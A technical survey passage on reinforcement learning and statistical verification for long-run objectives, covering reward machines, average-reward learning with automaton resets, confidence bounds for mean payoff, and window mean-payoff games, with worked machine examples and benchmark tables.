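Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no single discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even when the goal is only to reach a target. Reaching the target may take arbitrarily long, while discounted rewards depend mostly on the first steps. Averages can handle this goal because a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step from the moment the play reaches the target.

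For G F c, however, they showed that no average-reward machine works in every process if it sees only whether c is true at each step:

1. If c is always true, the machine's memory eventually repeats a cycle, and likewise if c is always false. Some process lets the controller choose between the two, so every cycle with c must have a higher average than every cycle without it. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is at least some ε > 0.
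2. If c is true only once in a very long time, the machine's average can be as close as we like to that of a cycle without c.
3. The machine therefore prefers docking with a success probability close to 1 to a patrol with sufficiently rare visits.

Le and colleagues' translation avoids this because its reward machine also takes the states and actions as input, and because they build a separate machine for each process. Alur and colleagues had left open whether this approach could work.

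### Learning the goal in the limit

The product is often not communicating, since a car that has visited the station can't undo the visit. Most convergence theorems for average-reward learning then don't apply. Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the failure probability is 1/k². Almost surely, only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on, the policy learned in each round is optimal. The same reasoning applies to the phased restarts used to bound regret.

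Nobody can say in advance which round that is. Alur and colleagues proved that a sufficient number of samples can't be computed from only the size of the process, the goal and the desired precision, even when the goal is just to reach a target or stay safe.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that the discount factors give no insight into when optimal policies appear. They also say that Le and colleagues prove only that the policies' values converge, but Le and colleagues' theorem covers exact optimality. The 2026 paper's algorithm learns to reach a target without using rewards. In stage k it assumes that no positive transition probability is below 2⁻ᵏ, and allows an error and a failure probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Almost surely, every policy from some stage on is optimal, and that stage depends on the smallest transition probability and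 on the gap between the best and second-best values.

On nine benchmarks, the learned policy typically reached its final quality at stage 2. On one of them, the bounds on the policy's value only began to converge around stage 16, so a learner may have an optimal policy long before the bounds are tight enough to show that it is optimal.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) instead guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that this still permits infinitely many suboptimal policies.

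### Learning from one uninterrupted run

The learners above can restart the process. Kazemi and colleagues want to learn from a single run without restarts, so they restrict the goals to absolute liveness goals. A goal is an absolute liveness goal if some play meets it and adding any finite history to the start of such a play gives another play that meets it. F c, G F c and F G c qualify, but "exactly one visit" doesn't, because the added history could contain another visit. A designer whose goal φ doesn't qualify can use F φ, "eventually φ", instead. In a communicating process, the best probability of meeting an absolute liveness goal is either 0 or 1.

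The product of a communicating process with an automaton may not be communicating. Kazemi and colleagues give the example (F G c) or (F G not c), which for the robot means eventually staying at the charger forever or eventually staying away forever. The automaton has a branch for each possibility, and the controller chooses when to enter one. The controller can't switch branches afterwards, so a learner that tries one branch can never explore the other.

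The remedy is a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the process where it is. Accepting transitions receive a reward of 1, resets incur a penalty K, and all other transitions receive 0. The product is now communicating, because the controller can steer the process to its starting state, reset the automaton, and go from there to any state of the product.

The penalty has to be large enough to make endless resetting unprofitable. A positional policy that resets with long-run frequency f > 0 averages at most

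(1 − f) − fK,

which is negative if K is at least 1/f. Policies that eventually stop resetting average at least 0. There are finitely many positional policies, so some K is large enough for all of them, and the best ones then reset only finitely often. If the best average is positive, accepting transitions keep occurring after the last reset, so the rest of the play meets the goal. By absolute liveness, the whole play meets it too. If the best average is 0, no policy can meet the goal.

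Differential Q-learning on the product therefore finds an optimal policy if K is large enough. But the required K depends on unknown frequencies, and Kazemi and colleagues criticize discount factors for the same reason. The guarantee also covers only positional policies on the product. For F G c, for example, a robot that leaves the charger more and more rarely, with a reset each time, still averages 1 but fails the goal.

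The method extends to weakly communicating processes if the goal also stays satisfied when any finite beginning of a run is deleted, as G F c does. Learning is faster if a reset happens automatically whenever the automaton enters a state from which it can't reach an accepting transition.

### The benchmarks against discounted methods

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two that use discounted Q-learning. The first, from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), turns the goal into one of reaching a target. The second, from Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), uses a discount factor that depends on the state.

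In the first experiment, no method could restart the process. Each method ran on each problem with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. On many problems, no combination made either discounted method meet the goal with positive probability. On every problem, some combinations made the average-reward method meet the goal with probability 1.

In the second experiment, only the discounted methods could restart. The table gives the training times in seconds, with settings tuned by hand:

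| Problem | States in product | Kazemi and colleagues | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
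| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three problems and the slowest on three others, including the two largest. It used a penalty of 1 on eight problems, but 2 on doublegrid and 150 on adverse.

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that average reward suits continuing tasks better than discounting. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the discounted methods, unlike the average-reward method, also had no action to reset the automaton, so a single wrong guess could trap them. A fairer test would give them that action too.

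### The best average among policies that meet the goal

Kazemi and colleagues also treat lexicographic goals, where the controller must first maximise the probability of meeting the goal and then, among the policies that do so, maximise an average reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it stays at the workbench and 0 otherwise, and must still visit the charger infinitely often. Each trip takes two steps, so if the robot works for k steps between visits, its average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 when k = 198. An average of 1 requires k to grow forever, which takes infinite memory, as with the perfect machine's inspections.

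To learn a nearly optimal policy, they add one bit of memory to the reward machine:

- While the bit is 0, the learner earns its ordinary rewards. At each step, the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β.
- While the bit is 1, every reward is lower than the worst ordinary reward, until an accepting transition switches the bit back to 0.
- The learner can also reset the automaton or the bit, at a high price.

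The learner spends most of its time collecting ordinary rewards, but occasionally has to make progress towards the goal. The robot works for 1/β steps on average before each trip, so its average reward is 1/(1 + 2β). For every ε > 0, a small enough β and a large enough penalty for resets lead to a finite-memory policy that meets the goal with the highest possible probability and comes within ε of the best average reward. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) had proved a similar approximation result for parity goals in known processes.

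Letting β shrink to 0 over time removes the remaining loss. Kazemi and colleagues state this for any sequence of probabilities that tends to 0, but the probabilities must also sum to infinity. With the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the robot almost surely keeps making trips forever. With 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the bit almost surely switches to 1 only finitely often, so the robot eventually stays at the workbench forever and fails the goal.

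In seven case studies, the learned policies met the goal with probability 1. On the two-state problem that the robot illustrates, the average reward was 0.999, and the best possible is 1. On the other six problems the best possible is 0, and the learner came within 0.005 of it on five and fell 0.1 short on one.

### Two recurring targets

A designer may also want to trade one recurring goal against another. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while requiring infinitely many visits to another set with probability at least q. For example, a robot could try to keep serving a group of customers while ensuring, with probability at least 0.95, that it keeps returning to its charger forever.

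Such problems may need both randomness and memory. If the two targets lie on opposite sides of a depot, a positional policy always goes to the same side, and tossing a coin once to choose between two such policies doesn't help. The controller can reach both targets infinitely often by alternating between the sides or by tossing a coin at every visit to the depot. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the constraint can be met, some optimal policy tosses a coin once at the start to choose between two policies. Each of these may randomize but depends only on the current state. With one bit of memory to record the last target visited, both can be deterministic.

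With a simulator, their learner finds the maximal end components from the transitions it has seen, collapses each into a single state, and solves a constrained average-reward problem on the result. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state–action pair to come within ε of both the best probability and the required q. B is an upper bound on the expected time before a positional policy settles into a recurrent class, and the learner has to know it. The number p is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside the maximal end components.

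The term 1/p is unavoidable, even with a single target. Suppose one plan settles at the target with probability 1/2, and a second leads to a state from which each attempt to return to the target succeeds with probability β. If β is 0, the first plan is better, but if β is positive, however small, the second visits the target infinitely often with probability 1. If β might be as small as one in a million, the learner needs on the order of a million samples to distinguish this from β = 0, even if it can tolerate an error of 1/4.

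If no bounds on B and p are known, the learner can run the algorithm repeatedly, each time with more samples, a larger guess for B and a smaller ε. Its policies almost surely approach the best probability and meet the constraint in the limit, but there is no way to tell how close they are at any given time. The guarantees cover a single constraint, and Wagner and colleagues leave multiple constraints and general ω-regular goals to future work.

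## Judging a finite record against a long-run requirement

A log of n steps records only the beginning of a play, and no finite beginning affects the limit-average payoff. Without assumptions about what produced the log, the machine's owner therefore can't conclude anything about the payoff from it, whether the requirement is payoff 1 or payoff at least 0.1.

The owner can estimate the long-run average from the log if the process is finite, the controller keeps using one finite-memory policy, and the play has already entered the recurrent class where it will stay. Under these conditions, the running averages almost surely converge to a fixed number. The policy of doubling phases shows why the second condition is necessary. Its running average swings between 0.836 and 0.873 forever, but a log that covers a single phase looks steady. If a learner never stops changing its policy, the owner needs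 a bound on regret to judge its long-run average.

### Cutting the log into cycles

Successive steps of "always run" are dependent, because a repair follows every breakdown. But *Fixed-width output analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* points out that a chain with discrete states starts afresh whenever it returns to a fixed state. The owner can therefore cut the log after each repair, and the resulting cycles are independent. As before, a cycle has one repair and an average of ten runs, so its mean length is μ = 11. Only the number of runs varies, so the variance of the cycle length is σ² = 0.9/0.1² = 90.

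According to a theorem in *Regenerative Simulation for Queueing Networks with Exponential or Heavier Tail Arrival Distributions* (2013), the long-run average of such a process is the mean reward of a cycle divided by its mean length, here 10/11. The theorem also gives a confidence interval. For this machine, the interval follows from the number of repairs alone, because the running average after n steps is

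aₙ = 1 − (number of repairs)/n.

Bozzi (2026), in *Regenerative Rejection Sampling*, reviews the central limit theorem for such counts. The number of cycles in n steps is approximately normal, with mean n/μ and variance nσ²/μ³. The μ³ arises because n steps contain about n/μ cycles, whose total length has a standard deviation of σ√(n/μ), and each extra step of length costs 1/μ of a cycle. Dividing the count by n gives

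variance of aₙ ≈ (90/11³)/n ≈ 0.068/n.

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard deviations:

| Steps in the log | Cycles, about | 95% margin | Interval if the log averages 0.909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.016 | 0.893 to 0.925 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 0.005 | 0.904 to 0.914 |

Only the longer log is long enough to distinguish 0.909 from a threshold of 0.9. An owner who doesn't know σ² and μ can estimate both from the observed cycle lengths.

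The margin depends more on the number of cycles than on the number of steps. Suppose the machine breaks ten times less often, but each repair step succeeds with probability 0.1. The long-run average is still 10/11, but a cycle now lasts 110 steps on average and the variance constant rises from 0.068 to 1.42. After 10,000 steps the margin is 0.023, and the owner needs about 210,000 steps to reduce it to 0.005.

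These margins rely on a normal approximation, which may be poor for short logs. *Nonasymptotic bounds on the mean square error for MCMC estimates* (2011) uses cycles to derive error bounds that hold for finite samples. It raises the confidence further by taking the median of several independent estimates.

A single log also can't establish a probability threshold. If the owner overhauled the machine and it now runs perfectly, the log contains no information about the 5% of overhauls that wreck the machine. To support "payoff at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.95", the owner needs logs from many machines. If 59 out of 59 machines reach a good recurrent class, the claim holds with 95% confidence, because a probability below 0.95 would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

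### Why a perfect log does not establish payoff 1

Suppose running the machine breaks it with probability one in a million. The chance of 10,000 runs without a breakdown is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99,

so about 99% of logs of this length are perfect. The long-run average is nevertheless 1/1.000001, which is below 1. A longer log only moves the problem, since for any length there is a breakdown probability small enough to leave most logs perfect.

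If the owner knows that a repair always takes one step, a perfect log does support the claim that the long-run average is above a high threshold. With 95% confidence, the breakdown probability is below 0.0003, because fewer than 5% of logs would be perfect if it were higher. The average is then at least 0.9997.

Without that knowledge, it is uncertain whether the payoff exceeds even a low threshold. If the one-in-a-million event wrecks the machine permanently, the payoff is almost surely 0, although most logs of 10,000 steps look the same as before. The interval from 0.904 to 0.914 has the same weakness, because it is valid only if the log contains every kind of transition that matters. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) state in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that no guarantee on the probability of ever reaching a target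 is possible without knowing either which transitions can happen or a positive lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

If the owner knows which transitions are possible, the test on recurrent classes decides payoff 1 without any log. For a threshold, the owner still has to estimate the probabilities, but may need only a rough estimate. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) studies proofs that one can check state by state, and extends them from finite Markov chains to infinite ones. To prove an average reward of at least 0.9 in a finite chain, it is enough to find a number h(s) for each state such that

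r(s) + Σ P(s′|s) h(s′) − h(s) ≥ 0.9.

For the machine, take h(up) = 0 and h(down) = −0.9. The condition holds with equality at down. At up it becomes 1 − 0.9p ≥ 0.9, where p is the breakdown probability, which is the earlier condition that p is at most 1/9. For a log of 10,000 steps with 909 breakdowns, the 95% confidence interval for p is 0.094 to 0.106, which lies entirely below 1/9.

A known lower bound on nonzero probabilities also makes payoff 1 testable. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, give an example with a bound of 0.01. If a set of states has an exit, the probability that a play visits each state 500 times without leaving is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. By the same reasoning, with a bound of one in a million, the owner would need about 4.6 million runs without a breakdown to be 99% confident that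 breakdowns are impossible.

Such bounds are easy to find for a randomized program, because its source code contains the probabilities. For a physical machine with rare and poorly understood failures, a list of possible failures may be easier to justify than a lower bound on their frequency.

### Published guarantees for the average

Daca and colleagues give the first statistical method with confidence bounds for the mean payoff of an unknown Markov chain, which can represent a process under a fixed finite-memory policy. The method needs only a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities, written p_min, and works on one play at a time:

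1. Watch for a set of states that the play keeps revisiting without leaving.
2. Wait until the play has visited every state in the set so often that an undiscovered exit is unlikely. If the play leaves, start again with the next set and demand more visits. The permitted errors halve each time, so their sum stays bounded.
3. Continue until the observed frequencies estimate all transition probabilities within the set precisely enough.
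4. Compute the average reward of the estimated chain.

The result is within the chosen precision with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted total error probability. Repeating the procedure on many plays estimates the expected payoff when there are several recurrent classes.

The guarantee requires a very long record. For "always run", with p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 50 visits to each state are enough for step 2. But to estimate the average to within 0.009, the method's formula requires about 57 million visits to each state, or about 630 million steps. The cycle method needed 10,000 steps for a smaller margin. The formula requires so many because it has to cover every chain with the same number of states and the same p_min, and because it bounds the effect of errors in the probabilities very conservatively.

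*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to finding the best average in an unknown MDP. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that the result is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm simulates the process repeatedly and maintains lower and upper bounds on the best average. It assigns some probability to successors it may not have seen, and counts them as 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound. It concentrates on end components that a good policy is likely to use.

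The proof of that guarantee has a gap. Kueffner and colleagues found that this algorithm and most related ones recompute their confidence intervals after each batch of samples, use the full error allowance each time, and stop when the interval is narrow enough. But an interval that is valid for a sample size fixed in advance may not be valid when the data determine when sampling stops.

Someone who monitors a machine can make the same mistake. Suppose the true average is exactly 0.9. A 95% confidence interval computed once excludes 0.9 about 5% of the time. But if the person recomputes the interval after every step, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will almost surely lie entirely above 0.9 eventually. If they stop then, they will wrongly conclude that the average is above 0.9.

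A simple fix is to divide the error allowance among the checks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with the stated probability. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous sound method. They develop their method for the probability of reaching a target, and say that it extends to other objectives that have a suitable robust value iteration. They found no case where the existing implementations reliably gave wrong answers, because those implementations use such wide intervals.

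| Work | What it estimates | What the user must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daca and colleagues | average under a fixed policy | p_min | proved |
| Agarwal and colleagues | best average in an MDP | p_min | flawed proof |
| Kueffner and colleagues | best probability of reaching a target | possible transitions, or p_min | proved |

### Window mean payoff

The window objective, which rules out long bad spells, also suits finite observation better than a limit does. Chatterjee and colleagues define several versions for a payoff threshold λ1:

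- Direct fixed window: from every position of the play, some window of at most ℓ steps has an average of at least λ1.
- Fixed window: the same holds from some position on.
- Bounded window: the play meets the fixed-window objective for some ℓ, which the designer doesn't have to choose.

A monitor can check the direct version with one running sum. It adds up reward minus λ1 until the sum is at least 0, then starts a new sum at the next step. It doesn't need separate sums for windows that start in between, because they also reach the threshold by the time this sum does. If the sum is still negative after ℓ steps, the play has violated the objective.

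The direct version also says how long to wait for a good average. The play splits into windows that meet the threshold, with at most ℓ − 1 steps left over, so

aₙ ≥ λ1(1 − (ℓ − 1)/n).

With λ1 = 0.8 and ℓ = 10, the running average is at least 0.79 from step 720 on. A limit-average requirement does not specify a step by which the running average must reach a given level.

Even so, a finite log can refute the direct version but can't confirm it, because the next window may fail. The other two versions don't depend on any finite beginning, so a log can neither refute nor confirm them without assumptions about the process.

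One of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples shows how strict windows are. With its weights rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, the play earns 0, then 1/2 for some number of steps, then 1, and repeats this pattern with one more step of 1/2 each time. The running averages converge to 1/2. But a window that starts at a 0 has an average below 1/2 until the next 1, and that wait grows by one step with each repetition. The play therefore fails all three objectives for λ1 = 1/2, although its total reward is never more than 1/2 below what a constant reward of 1/2 would give.

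### Solving for windows

The algorithm for solving a game with a fixed window subtracts λ1 from every reward and computes the best total that the controller can guarantee over each horizon from 1 to ℓ. It removes the states where all these totals are negative and repeats this on the remaining states until no more can be removed. The states that are left satisfy the direct version. For the fixed-window objective, the algorithm adds the states from which the controller can force the play into one of these states, then repeats the whole procedure on the other states.

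In the original machine with λ1 = 0.8, running earns 0.2, going slow earns 0 and repair earns −0.8. If an opponent decides when the machine breaks, the controller can count on only one successful run after a repair, so the best total it can guarantee from down is −0.6, whatever the horizon. This removes down, and with it the option of running. Going slow in up still earns 0, so up survives, and the controller can reach it from down by a repair. For any λ1 above 0.8, going slow also earns less than 0, so no state survives.

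The difficulty depends on the kind of window and the number of reward functions:

| Objective in a game | One reward function | Several reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| limit average | in NP and coNP | coNP-complete |
| fixed window | polynomial in the size of the game and ℓ | EXPTIME-complete |
| bounded window | in NP and coNP, at least as hard as the limit average | no primitive recursive algorithm |

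The last entry means that the running time of any algorithm must grow faster than every fixed tower of exponentials. For one reward function, fixed windows had the advantage of a known polynomial-time algorithm until November 2026, when Lu, Xiao and Fang published one for the limit average.

Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising Expectation with Guarantees for Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, combine windows with expectation. Their example is a power plant that must supply 10 MW on average. Producing 240 MW for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23 meets this requirement, but is useless without storage. A window of one hour rules it out. They define the window value of a play as the highest threshold it meets, and maximise its expectation subject to a guaranteed minimum:

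| The minimum must hold | Policy needed for fixed windows |
|---|---|
| on every play | finite memory, no randomness, but possibly only near-optimal |
| almost surely | at most ℓ memory states, no randomness |
| with probability at least p | finite memory and, in general, randomness |

All three problems can be solved in polynomial time for fixed windows, if ℓ counts as part of the input size, and are in both NP and coNP for bounded windows. To guarantee a minimum on every play, the controller aims for a high expected value for a fixed number of steps and then, if necessary, switches once to a safe policy. Infinite memory doesn't improve the result here, although it does in the corresponding limit-average problem.

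For the machine with the overhaul, suppose the window value must be at least 0.8 with probability at least 0.97. The controller can overhaul with probability 0.6 and otherwise go slow forever, which gives an expected window value of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.89. In the similar limit-average problem, with a minimum of 0.9, the controller could achieve 0.934 because it could run the machine whenever it didn't overhaul it.

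### What windows give up

In games without chance, a player gives up little by meeting the stricter objective. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a player who can force an average strictly above λ1 can also meet the bounded-window objective for λ1. The loss can be large when chance is involved. For example, without the overhaul, an owner who goes slow to avoid long bad spells loses about 0.109 per step.

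The loss in average payoff can grow as the machine becomes more reliable. If running broke it only once in a billion runs, "always run" would average about 0.999999999. But any finite pattern of breakdowns would still almost surely recur forever, so the best window value would remain 0.8. An owner who could accept one bad spell in a million years instead needs a requirement on how often bad spells occur.
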